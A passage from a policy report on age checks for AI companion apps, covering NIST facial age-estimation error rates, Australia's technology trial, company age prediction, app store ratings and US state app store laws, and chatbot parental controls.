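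### What NIST found in eleven million photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest public test of facial age estimation covered in this report. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on about 11 million photographs of people whose ages it knows. The photographs come from visa applications in Mexico, US arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST keeps the photographs on its own servers, which makes it harder for developers to tune their software to the test.

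Hanaoka and colleagues found that the best age-estimation algorithm's average error on one set of visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024. By August 2025, the best average error for 18- to 24-year-olds in immigration-office photos was 2.2 years. The worked example's standard deviation of 3 years is equivalent to an average error of about 2.4 years, which is similar to that of the better algorithms.

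Hanaoka and colleagues also report how often each algorithm estimates that a minor is 25 or older, because an average error doesn't show how many minors pass as adults. The table below shows five of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 results, including those with the lowest (Idemia's), median (Ondato's) and highest (Hangzhuo AIlu's) rates for 17-year-olds.

| Developer | 14-year-olds who pass as 25+ | 16-year-olds | 17-year-olds | Adults aged 18–71 estimated to be under 25 |
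|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12.6% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| Ondato | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 4.8% |

Accuracy depends heavily on the supplier. Two AI companion apps could both truthfully advertise facial age estimation with a challenge age of 25, yet one might let through 2% of 17-year-olds and the other more than half.

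Even the best results are worse than the worked example predicts. If errors followed a bell curve, well under 1% of 17-year-olds would pass as 25, but the median algorithm passed 7.8%. Very large overestimates are evidently more common than that, probably in part because the software consistently overestimates some people's ages.

In the last column, even a perfect algorithm would send 13% of adults to a second check, because NIST gave each year of age from 18 to 71 equal weight and seven of those 54 years are below 25. The column therefore doesn't measure accuracy, and a lower figure can result from overestimating ages. Yoti's is lower because it overestimated the ages of a good many young adults, and Hangzhuo AIlu's is low because it overestimated almost everyone's.

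The 13% figure is far too optimistic for a companion service. According to traffic data, about 52% of Character.AI's American web visitors were between 18 and 24. If its users had the same age distribution, even a perfectly accurate system with a challenge age of 25 would send about half of the adults to a second check. Users who object to showing identification might then leave, which gives a company with a young audience a commercial reason to choose a lower threshold.

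Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the results for different ages into a single score for missed minors. They say the score gives less weight to younger children, who are less likely to attempt an age check. But the published scores are lower than a simple average of the rates for each age, and that weighting couldn't produce a lower score. The rates for each age are safer to use. They also suit companions better, since the Australian survey found that children aged 13 to 15 used companions about as often as those aged 16 and 17.

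### Whose age the software gets wrong

In NIST's results, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys of the same ages to pass as 25 or older with 30 of the 33 algorithms. Yoti's newest version in those results passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. A service that relied on it would protect boys much better than girls, even if its overall pass rate for minors looked acceptable.

Differences by region of birth, which NIST uses as a rough proxy for ethnicity, can be even larger. One Innovatrics algorithm passed about 17% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa, 2% of 17-year-old men born there and no 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. Its average error was among the lowest in the test, so a buyer who looked only at the average would have missed these differences. Some of the groups were small, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

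Picture quality also affects accuracy. NIST notes that its border photos, which officers took with a webcam, often have poor lighting or show the head at an angle. Yoti's average error for young adults was 4.3 years on these photos, compared with 3.3 years on the immigration-office portraits. A teenager's selfie in a dim bedroom is probably closer in quality to the border photos.

Errors also differ between individuals. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on photos that the artist Noah Kalina had taken of himself almost every day for years. All six algorithms in the first round tended to overestimate his age by about five years. Their estimates also fluctuated from day to day, although his camera and pose barely changed.

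The 25% in the worked example is therefore an average over many 16-year-olds. The software will classify some of them as adults nearly every time and others almost never. The daily variation also makes a borderline user more likely to pass if allowed a second or third attempt, so a service's limit on retries affects how many minors it misses.

NIST's test measures how often age-estimation software misjudges people who aren't trying to fool it. It uses stored photographs, so it leaves out live sessions in which people can try again, and it doesn't measure the effect of disguises or cosmetics. Minors who are trying to get in could well pass more often than the results show.

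NIST has updated the results several times since August 2025, most recently on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports on the May 2026 round, in which average errors and differences between demographic groups fell among the newest algorithms. Dermalog had the lowest rate of under-age users passing as 25, at 1.7%, with a margin of about one percentage point. That rate can't be used to measure progress since 2025, when several algorithms scored below 1% on NIST's combined measure, because the two figures were presumably calculated differently.

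### Australia's trial of finished products

NIST tests software on photographs, whereas Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial looked at products that a website could buy. The Australian Government says the trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, age estimates based on faces or hand movements, and systems that infer age from existing information about a user. The government said the results showed that age assurance is practical and effective.

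The detailed findings are more cautious. According to Biometric Update, the trial found that systems are less certain in a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, and that the chance of a wrong decision "tends to zero outside a reasonable buffer". Biometric Update inferred that a service for over-18s should probably set its threshold at 21.

NIST's figures suggest that a challenge age of 21 is too low for most algorithms. Even with a challenge age of 25, the median algorithm passed nearly 8% of 17-year-olds, who are eight years below it. Lowering the threshold to 21 would let more through. A three-year buffer might be enough for an unusually accurate product used in good lighting, but a company would need test results for that product to justify it.

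The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* also reports that some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults, and people who present as female and are near an age limit. Indigenous Australians were underrepresented. Covered faces, bad lighting, odd angles and cheap cameras led to more errors. These findings agree with NIST's, even though the two projects used different methods.

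Lower age limits are even harder to check. The trial found that systems consistently underperformed at the 13+ limit, and Rijo reports that Ofcom says few products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. A service that admits older teenagers but not younger ones therefore has a harder task than one that bars everyone under 18.

Errors are inevitable for users close to a limit of 16, and services will need another method to correct them, according to Identity Week's account of the trial's report. The system's accuracy therefore depends partly on its appeal process. Wrongly blocking many 19-year-olds might be acceptable if they can correct the error in a minute, but not if they have to wait a week for someone to check their passport.

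Critics have questioned the trial's independence. The Free Speech Union, an Australian advocacy group, objects that some of the trial's members resigned in protest, including John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights organisation. It adds that the 1,200-page report had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed. The published report also contained at least one factual mistake. It stated that Snap's age estimation uses biometric information, but it uses information about behaviour, according to a correction to Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A*.

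These objections are good reasons to be wary of the trial's broadest claims, such as that age checks can be "private, robust and effective". A single reviewer, chosen by the people under review, is weak scrutiny for a document that a regulator then relied on. But a bias towards the industry is unlikely to explain the unfavourable findings, such as the grey zone and the poor results at 13, and NIST independently found similar weaknesses.

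### What companies disclose about age prediction

NIST's results are based on photographs, so they can't be used to judge age prediction, the method that several chatbot companies now use first. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* covers this type of method, including how it performs for people with little digital history, but the performance of a company's own software depends on the data that company holds.

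OpenAI has said its software for placing users in ChatGPT for Teens considers how long an account has existed, what times of day it is active, how its use changes over time and the user's stated age. Google has said it looks at what signed-in users search for and which kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Meta has said it uses AI to look for teenagers who gave an adult birth date on Instagram. Character.AI's software used the types of characters people talked to and information from linked accounts.

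To judge how accurate age-check software is, an outsider would need to know what share of minors it misses and what share of adults it flags as minors. A list of the signals it uses doesn't include these error rates. They are especially important for users aged 16 to 20, because many 19-year-old students keep the same hours as 17-year-olds, watch the same videos and ask for help with similar essays.

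Companies may find it hard to measure what share of minors their software mistakes for adults. Adults who are wrongly restricted tend to complain, and the company learns of the error when they verify their age. Minors who are mistaken for adults have no reason to complain, so appeals don't reveal those errors, and a company that tuned its software to reduce complaints would probably miss more minors. To measure both kinds of error, it would have to establish the real ages of a random sample of users, including some whom the software classified as adults with high confidence.

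### Meta's settlement and the age behind each limit

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general about harm to young people on Instagram and Facebook. It admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The lawsuit alleged that Meta had collected data from children under 13 while relying on the ages they reported (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*).

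Meta's agreement with a bipartisan group of attorneys general limits users under 18 to two hours a day on Meta's apps and blocks them between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that teenagers can't turn off the daily limits. The agreement also stops them from seeing likes or using cosmetic surgery filters, and silences notifications at night by default.

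All these limits work only for teenagers whom Meta recognises as teenagers. A 15-year-old with an adult birth date would keep likes and late-night use unless a check caught the false date. The limits also give teenagers a new reason to claim to be adults, because an adult account is now much less restricted than a teenager's. Meta could therefore miss more minors even if its software stayed equally accurate, because more of them would claim to be adults.

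Meta also argues that TikTok and YouTube should adopt the same rules, because teenagers who face limits on one app "simply move to another". This movement between apps is plausible, but Meta would benefit commercially if its rivals were restricted too.

### Why many of the flagged users are adults

Age prediction runs on every account, so even a small error rate among adults can affect many people. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000 minors and 9,000 adults, and its software misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. It would miss 120 minors and flag 450 adults.

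| | Treated as adults | Flagged as minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Adults | 8,550 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Total | 8,670 | 1,330 | 10,000 |

The system lets 120 minors through and wrongly flags 450 adults, who make up 34% of all the users it flags. It makes more errors on adults because there are nine times as many of them, even though its error rate for adults is less than half its rate for minors.

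The share of flagged users who are adults depends heavily on what proportion of all users are minors. If only 2% of the users were minors, the same software would miss just 24 of them, but 74% of the people it flagged would be adults. A service that few minors use will therefore wrongly flag more adults for each minor it catches, even if its software is equally good. This means the share of successful appeals depends as much on a company's mix of users as on its technology.

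If all 450 wrongly flagged adults proved their age on appeal, the service would correct all its errors about adults. But if one in ten of the flagged minors also passed, for example with a relative's document, another 88 would get through, raising the number of missed minors from 120 to 208. A strict first check followed by a weak appeal can therefore miss a larger share of minors than the check's published error rate.

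Character.AI had an estimated 2 million minors among its 20 million monthly users. If age-check software missed 12% of minors and mistook 5% of adults for minors, it would have missed 240,000 minors on the platform and asked 900,000 adults to prove their age.

### Why one check at sign-up isn't enough

An age check at sign-up covers only the person who takes it. Later logins don't establish who is using the account. Maya, the invented 15-year-old with her mother's old phone, could use an account that her mother had verified with a genuine passport, so even an accurate check wouldn't keep her out.

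Better age estimation wouldn't help with this, or with an older sibling who passes the check as a favour. Neither NIST's error rates nor calculations like the one above include such cases. The total number of minors on a service is the number the age check misses plus the number using accounts that adults verified.

A service can connect the check more closely to the user. German law requires providers of pornography and other material it considers harmful to minors to combine reliable identification with secure authentication each time the user gets access (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, 2026). One product in the Australian trial used face recognition to link the proof of age to a particular person and kept that data off the company's servers.

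Checking at every login is a burden, though, because the most frequent users may open a companion app dozens of times a day. A service could instead repeat the check at random, or only when something changes, such as a new device or a sudden shift in how the user writes. Age prediction keeps running after sign-up, so it might catch Maya from what she writes about school. But it could also mistake a 45-year-old parent for a minor because they mention a maths teacher when asking for advice about their child.

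Each further check also gives an adult another chance to fail. In the worked example, a 25-year-old had a 9% chance of being estimated as under the threshold of 21. If the errors were independent, a 25-year-old checked four times a year would have about a 31% chance of failing at least once that year. In practice, the same people would tend to fail repeatedly, so a small group of young-looking adults would account for most of the failures.

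### What age checks cost in privacy

A service has to check adults as well in order to find the minors. In *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, Liu and Scheffler (2026) studied 25 American states that require pornography sites to verify age, 16 of which explicitly accept traditional identity documents. They warn that disclosing such sensitive information increases the risk of surveillance and data breaches, and may deter adults from material they have a legal right to see.

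The objection is stronger for AI companions than for most websites. A companion service may hold months of conversations about a user's sex life, illnesses or marriage. If the service also has a copy of the user's driving licence, a single breach could link all those conversations to their legal name and address.

Facial age estimation needs less information, but a face is still sensitive, and users have to trust the company to delete the image. Age prediction asks users for nothing new, but it relies on analysing what they do or say in their accounts, and a company that wants better predictions has a reason to keep more of that record for longer.

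Lueks and colleagues point out that, under European privacy law, a company may need a parent's consent to handle a child's data, but has to handle the data to find out whether the user is a child. They describe this problem as unsolved.

### Deleting the evidence

One reply to the privacy objection is to delete the data. Liu and Scheffler found that 18 of the 25 states forbid companies from keeping personal information after the check, and five others forbid keeping it at any point. A company that has deleted a passport photo can't lose it in a later breach, though the photo is still vulnerable during the check.

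Users can't see whether a company has deleted their data as promised, and some vendors expect pressure to keep it. The Australian trial found that some were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, Biometric Update reported. The trial criticised this as unnecessary and disproportionate data collection.

Those vendors were responding to a real difficulty, because a regulator who suspects that a companion service lets children through needs evidence of what its checks did. The company could keep the date, method and result of each check and delete the image of the face or document. That record would be enough to show that a service had skipped its checks, but not that a particular 14-year-old had passed with an adult's passport. Regulators could fill some of that gap by testing the checks with volunteers of known ages, which would also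 be better evidence of accuracy than stored images.

### Proving an age range and nothing else

Another reply is to avoid giving the service the data at all. A trusted organisation, such as a government office or a bank, checks a person's age once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a companion service checks whether the user is at least 18, the phone sends proof that they are. The service verifies the signature but doesn't receive a name or birth date. Some designs use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it.

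A proof of age stored on a phone would remove most of the error near 18, because it relies on a recorded birth date. It could also keep users' identities hidden from the companion service. But if the phone sends the same code to every website, the websites could match their records and track one person across them. If the phone has to contact the issuer each time, the issuer could learn that someone is trying to open a romantic chatbot. A well-designed system avoids both problems by using a new proof for each visit, without involving the issuer.

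Strong anonymity makes it harder to detect adults lending their credentials to minors. A service that can't link two proofs to the same credential can't tell when one adult's credential has opened accounts for ten teenagers. Designers can limit how often a credential works, or require the owner's face or fingerprint to unlock it. Either measure would stop some lending, but a willing parent can still unlock the credential and hand over the phone. Adults without identity documents may be unable to get a credential.

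Guidelines from the European Commission, which Lueks and colleagues summarise, set five criteria for judging an age check: accuracy, reliability in everyday conditions, resistance to circumvention, intrusion on users' rights, and whether it discriminates. Where several methods are about equally effective, a platform has to use the least intrusive. A companion platform would therefore need a good reason to collect passport copies if an anonymous proof of age kept out just as many minors. This rule is harder to apply to facial estimation, which reveals less than a passport but, on NIST's figures, can miss far more 17-year-olds.

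## Age ratings and age information in app stores

An app store can confirm to an AI companion app that the account holder is over 18 without sharing their name, face or birth date, or it can block the download based on the app's age rating. Both methods depend on the account having the right age, and blocking also depends on the app having the right rating.

### Who decides that an app is suitable for a 12-year-old

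Developers largely rate their own apps. On Apple's store, the developer fills in a questionnaire about the app's content, and the answers determine the rating, which can vary by country. In Brazil, for example, an app is rated 18+ if its developer reports that it contains loot boxes (paid prizes with random contents), according to Help Net Security's *Apple blocks 18+ app downloads in select markets*.

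Developers on Google Play also fill in a questionnaire, but an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, turns their answers into a rating. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found "nudify" apps in both stores, some of them approved for minors. Its *Dangerous by Design* includes a Google spokesperson's reply that the coalition, not Google, sets the ratings. Google still decides which apps to carry, and it suspended many of the ones the group found.

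Apple reviews apps before publishing them, so Defend Young Minds, a website for parents, exaggerates when it argues that nobody double-checks what developers tell Apple. But the review let through 15 apps that Apple removed following the Tech Transparency Project's investigation. Companions are probably harder to review than games, because a reviewer can play a game's levels but can't read the conversations users will later have with a companion.

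Apple moved to a new age-rating scale in July 2025, with five ratings from 4+ to 18+, and gave developers until the end of January 2026 to complete its questionnaire. Outside the places with special rules, these ratings block nothing until someone turns on parental controls. In Australia, Brazil and Singapore, Apple blocks downloads of 18+ apps until users confirm that they are adults. This gives developers a reason to understate a companion's explicit content in the questionnaire, because a 16+ rating lets them keep customers who won't confirm their age.

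### How companion apps are rated

Character.AI's rating went from 12+ to 17+ in about July 2024, after all three children in the lawsuits had started using it. Low ratings are still common among companion apps. PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising, reports on a July 2026 count by Deepsee.io, a firm that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable apps. Of 4,346 AI character and companion apps in the two stores, 2,589 (60%) had ratings that left them open to minors. The 1,464 apps on Google Play had about 610 million downloads in total.

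The 60% figure is the share of these apps that are open to minors. Some of them may be quite tame, so their ratings are not necessarily wrong. Deepsee.io's cut-off for Apple was 12+, which comes from Apple's old rating scale, so some of the ratings may have been out of date.

Two American child-safety groups, Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action, worked with a researcher to review as many apps rated 12+ or lower as they could in 24 hours. They found more than 200 with content or features they considered unsuitable for those ages, including AI girlfriend apps, according to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children are prevalent*. Because the groups chose categories they expected to be risky, their count can't be used to estimate the share of apps in the whole store that are rated wrongly.

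Even an honest answer can produce a rating that misses the risk of emotional dependence, because ratings, like Australia's codes, are about content.

### From a birth date to an age signal

An age signal is based on the age on the store account, not on the app's rating. When the user opens a companion app, the app requests an age range from the phone and specifies up to three cutoff ages. According to PPC Land, an app that specifies 13, 15 and 18 receives a range of under 13, 13 to 14, 15 to 17, or 18 or over. The app can then block the user, open a teen version or do nothing.

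Apple also tells the app whether someone only stated the user's age or, in some regions, whether Apple checked a payment card or a government document. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 18 produces the same age range as a 40-year-old whose passport was checked, and an app can tell them apart only by reading this extra field. A companion service could admit users whose documents Apple has checked and require a face scan from other users listed as adults.

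Birthdays cause a smaller error because app stores don't update a user's age range immediately. Apple keeps sending the old range until the anniversary of the day the user declared their age, so that an app that checks every day can't work out the birth date. A user who turns 18 could therefore be wrongly restricted for almost a year, unless they change the setting by hand. Google updates its range within two to eight weeks of the birthday.

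Users can generally refuse to share their age range, except where the law requires it. That exception may not work as Apple describes: in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one developer reports that some Texas users could still decline, which left the app with no age for them. Treating such users as minors would be the safest response for a companion app, but it would annoy adults who declined for privacy.

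An age signal can also create legal duties, because American law gives companies extra obligations once they know that a user is under 13, and receiving an age range from Apple may count as knowing. The law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) advises developers to consider this.

### What the state laws require

Texas, Utah and Louisiana have passed "app store accountability acts". These laws require app stores to establish every user's age group, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or buys anything in one. A similar law in Alabama takes effect on 1 January 2027. California requires an age signal but no parental consent.

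| State | Where the age comes from | Parent must approve a minor's downloads | Who can enforce the law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | A "commercially reasonable" check by the store | Yes | Attorney general | Enforceable since 28 May 2026, during an appeal |
| Utah | A check by the store, plus a parent's statement for minors | Yes | Minors and parents, for some violations | Duties start 6 May 2027 |
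| Louisiana | A check by the store | Yes | Attorney general | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| California | An age stated when someone sets up the account | No | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |

In Texas, Apple requires new users under 18 to join a family group, where a parent has to approve each download, according to MacRumors (2025). The rule applies whatever the app's rating. If the rule had existed in 2023, J.F., the Texas boy whose parents had blocked apps rated above 12+, would have needed their approval to install Character.AI. They might still have given it, because they didn't know what the app was.

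So far, Apple and Google have applied the Texas rules only to new accounts, meaning those created since late May or early June 2026. A 15-year-old who keeps an older account may notice no change.

Parents in Texas can also withdraw their consent. PPC Land reports that Apple then stops the app from opening on the child's device and notifies the developer. Apple leaves the child's account to the developer, so if the developer does nothing and the companion has a website, the child may still be able to use it in a browser.

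### Utah's stronger and weaker law

The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) extended the state's law to existing accounts, which stores will have to check within 12 months of the start date. A developer will also be able to require a store to refuse its app to every minor's account. The developer of an adults-only companion could then enforce the age limit in its terms of service without collecting anyone's age.

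The amended law also covers cases where the age group from the store differs from the one in the developer's own data. When a developer first sets up its safety features, it must use the lower one. Suppose Maya, the invented 15-year-old on her mother's account, entered her real age when she joined a companion service in Utah. The service would have to give her any protections it has for 15-year-olds, even though the store's signal lists her as an adult.

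Other changes weakened the law. The original text required developers to use the store's age data to enforce their own age limits, but the new text only permits them to. The amendments also removed the state's limited power to enforce the law. Minors and parents can still sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only for a short list of violations, such as enforcing terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent. The law gives them no right to sue a store merely for failing to check an age, or a companion service merely for ignoring the store's age data.

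These changes also ended a constitutional challenge that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Apple and Google, had filed in February 2026. MediaPost's *Utah AG Won't Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads* reported that the state's attorney general told the court that officials had no authority to enforce the law. With no state enforcer left to sue, the group dropped the case. The lack of state enforcement makes the law harder to challenge in court, but it also lets companies ignore the law more easily.

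The law's Senate sponsor, Todd Weiler, defended it to Deseret News (2026) by saying that most businesses already respect the principle that minors can't enter into contracts, and that the law applies this principle to app stores. That is a good reason to involve a parent when a companion's terms claim rights over a child's conversations, but it has less to do with what the companion says to the child afterwards.

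### California's signal and what a company knows

California's law doesn't require parental consent, but it could still matter for AI companions. Bloomberg Government's *States Use App Store Controls to Keep Online Content From Minors* reports that developers will have to request the age signal when a user downloads and launches an app, and that the law will then treat them as knowing the user's age range. Companies can now limit their duties under SB 243, the state's AI companion law, by not asking users' ages, but the signal should make that much harder from January 2027.

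If a parent sets up a child's phone as an adult's, every app on it will receive the wrong age range. A companion service could then cite that range to justify treating the child as an adult. Louisiana's amendments carry a similar risk because they generally let developers rely on the app store's age and consent signals, even though a companion's chats may contain better evidence of the user's age.

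### The Texas case

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to start. He compared the law to requiring every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter or buy a book (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). He applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a state to show that its law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

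The Fifth Circuit appeals court lifted the block on the Texas law on 28 May 2026 and gave its reasons a week later. It wrote that an app listing proposes a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Courts apply an easier test to rules on commercial speech, requiring only a reasonable fit between the state's goal and its method. The court found that Texas would probably pass this test. Two of the three judges supported this reasoning, while the third agreed only with the decision to let the law take effect.

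The law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes all online age-check mandates, criticised the court for lifting the block before it gave any reasons (*Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*). The challengers then went to the Supreme Court, where Justice Samuel Alito turned them down on 6 July in two one-sentence orders (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The orders left the law in force without deciding whether it is constitutional.

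The appeals court heard the case on 4 August, and Texas can enforce the law until it rules. Much of the hearing was about whether an app store is more like a bookstore or a shopping mall (Swift, 2026, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*). The judges also seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman, who would then have to weigh the law's constitutional uses against its unconstitutional ones. Requiring a parent's consent for a sexual role-play app would be much easier to defend than requiring it for a newspaper's app.

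### Australia makes stores answer for ratings

Australia's code for app stores addresses inaccurate app ratings, which the American laws mostly don't. Stores must ensure that apps have appropriate ratings and must use age assurance before anyone downloads an 18+ app, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*. In Texas, a developer isn't liable for a wrong rating if it followed common industry standards consistently and in good faith. Utah's law doesn't require anyone to have a rating system.

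Without the duty on ratings, the age check would do little to keep minors from downloading AI companions, because a store that checks ages only for 18+ downloads won't check anyone who picks a companion rated 12+. Deepsee.io's count suggests there are many such apps.

eSafety's warning that it might act against stores carrying noncompliant AI services drew little response from the two largest. When Reuters asked for comment in March 2026, Google declined and Apple didn't respond. Apple had said on its website that it would use "reasonable methods" to stop minors downloading 18+ apps, without specifying them. For a small developer, losing its place in Apple's store would cut off most new iPhone users who don't go to its website.

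### How far a store's check reaches

The best argument for checking ages in the app store is that regulators can supervise two large store operators far more easily than thousands of small developers. Deepsee.io found thousands of companion apps in the two stores it searched. A single check also spares adults from showing a passport to every service they try.

Minors have several ways around an app store's block on 18+ downloads. Suppose that 1,000 minors want an AI companion, and that 300 go to a website and 700 to an app store. Of the 700, 140 use a parent's device or an account with a false age, so the store recognises the other 560 as minors. Suppose also that 40% of companions are rated 18+, which is about the highest share consistent with Deepsee.io's count, and that the minors choose a companion at random. The block would then stop 224 of them, who could still pick a companion with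 a lower rating.

A rule like Texas's would send all 560 requests to a parent. It would work better than the block if parents refused at least 40% of them. They might not, because few parents have tried a companion and they may not recognise one by name. An age signal would also cover all 560, but it would protect only the minors whose chosen service acted on it.

Neither method affects the 300 who use a website. Apple's signal doesn't cover the mobile web. Utah's law counts browsers as pre-installed apps, so a parent may have to approve one, but approving it in effect allows every companion that runs in it.

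Except for Deepsee.io's 40%, these numbers are invented, but Apple and Google could replace some of them with real ones. They can count how many Texas parents have received a request for a companion app and how many refused. They could publish those totals without identifying any family, which would show whether parental consent is stopping downloads or parents mostly approve them.

### Should stores or services do the checking?

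In February 2025, Apple argued that individual apps should check ages, while the store passes on an age range when a parent agrees. MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, later tried to persuade the governor of Texas to veto the state's law. Apple's main objection is that people would have to hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app.

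The Fifth Circuit replied that the burden is minimal, because stores may use any commercially reasonable method. CCIA (2026) describes the same law as requiring everyone in Texas to show government identification or other proof of age. How intrusive the law is depends on which methods the stores choose. Apple's example also points to a practical problem, which is that a parent who has approved a dozen homework and weather apps may not look closely at the next request, which could be for a companion app.

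Kate Charlet, who directs Google's privacy and safety policy, objected in June 2025 that a central age check multiplies the risk by sending children's data to every developer that asks for it. Supporters can answer that developers receive only an age range, that Texas makes them delete it after use and that Utah forbids them to share it. Those rules are hard to enforce against a one-person companion service abroad, which may be the kind of developer that shouldn't know which users are 13.

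Meta has campaigned for the opposite arrangement, in which the store checks a user's age once and asks the parent for approval. This would be simpler for families, but it would also move much of the cost and legal risk from Meta to Apple and Google. Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* (2025) reports that small developers are caught between the two sides. Meta, Apple and Google each favour the plan that leaves more of the work to someone else, so their arguments need checking, but they could still be right.

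Child-safety groups disagree about what age checks are for. The American Principles Project, a conservative group, welcomed the Texas law as a victory for parents who want more control (*Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act*, 2026). Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* recommends that no one under 18 use companions and calls on developers to go beyond self-declaration. The Texas law lets a parent approve a companion for a 13-year-old, which the American Principles Project would call a parent's right and Common Sense Media would call a failure.

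Civil-liberties groups object to how many apps the laws cover. The ACLU (2026) told the Fifth Circuit that the Texas law will affect a wide range of apps that adults and minors use for protected speech. Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (2025), one of the groups that sued, calls app stores "libraries for digital content". In its own complaint, CCIA (2025) argued that the law is unnecessary because parents already have tools to control what their children use. Texas replied that a child with a phone can agree to the sale of their data without a parent knowing. The existing tools help only parents who have switched them on, whereas the Texas law makes asking a parent the default.

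These objections are much weaker against a law that covers only adult companion apps, since those apps' own terms already exclude minors. But to apply such a law, a store would have to know which apps are adult companions, and stores now rely largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire. A duty on ratings like Australia's, or audits by someone other than the developer, would have to be in place before the law could work.

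## How parental controls and device limits perform in tests and in homes

The app store's role ends once a chatbot is on a child's phone, and most further limits depend on the parent. Parents can use device controls, which come with the phone, tablet or computer and apply to whatever runs on it, and service controls, which the chatbot company provides for a single account.

On a device, a parent can set up a child account with the child's real birth date, approve each download, limit screen time and filter websites. The parent can see that a child spent 90 minutes in a companion app, but not whether the child was writing a detective story or engaging in sexual role-play. Download approval works even for apps the parent has never heard of, but it doesn't cover websites. A web filter can block a companion's site only if it recognises the site.

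Service controls let a company change what its chatbot will discuss with a teenager and warn a parent about a particular subject. But they only work within that company's product.

### Linked accounts, weekly emails and lists of topics

In ChatGPT for Teens, a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a linked parent can block ChatGPT during "Quiet hours", make new chats start in a tutoring mode, and turn off features such as voice and memory. Parents can't read the conversations, but they may get an alert naming the type of concern after trained reviewers look at signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating. Teenagers without a linked parent still have content limits, but their parents don't get alerts.

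Character.AI launched its parental tool in March 2025, when minors could still chat freely. It emails parents a weekly summary of how long their teenager spent on the service and which characters they talked to most. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) reported that the teenager has to sign up for the tool and enter the parent's address. The summaries leave out the conversations themselves to protect the teenager's privacy, according to ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*. A teenager hiding a romantic chatbot is unlikely to sign up, so the emails probably go mostly to parents who already knew about the app.

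In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), Meta announced that it would let parents turn off teenagers' one-to-one chats with its AI characters or block individual characters. In January 2026, Meta said it would instead suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version, to which the promised controls would apply. Unlike a parental control, the suspension protects teenagers whose parents never open a settings page.

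Teenagers can still use Meta's AI assistant, and parents who supervise them can see up to ten topics the teenagers asked about in the past week. These topics are broad. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about a friend's brothers appears under "Relationships", which also covers subjects such as couples and "interactions with AI". A parent therefore can't tell from the list whether a teenager has become attached to a chatbot.

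*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended the topic lists to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. Since July, Meta has also offered alerts about suicide and self-harm to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*.

| Control | What a parent can stop | What a parent can see | What it depends on |
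|---|---|---|---|
| Download approval | New apps | The app's name and rating | The child using their own account on a managed device |
| Device time limit | Use beyond a set time | Minutes spent in each app | The child using a managed device |
| Web filter | Sites the filter recognises | Often the sites visited | The child using a managed device or network |
| ChatGPT's linked accounts | Use during set hours, and some features | Alerts about a few serious risks | The teenager keeping the link and using that account |
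| Character.AI's weekly email | Nothing | Time spent and most-used characters | The teenager signing up |
| Meta's supervision tools | Use beyond a set time | Broad topics, and alerts about self-harm | The parent turning supervision on, and the teenager using that account |

A parent or teenager can unlink their ChatGPT accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them, so unlinking is a poor way to hide ChatGPT use. But the link covers only the teenager's own account, so a parent learns nothing from it about a teenager who uses ChatGPT on a friend's account.

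### An hour of talk about self-harm, and no alert

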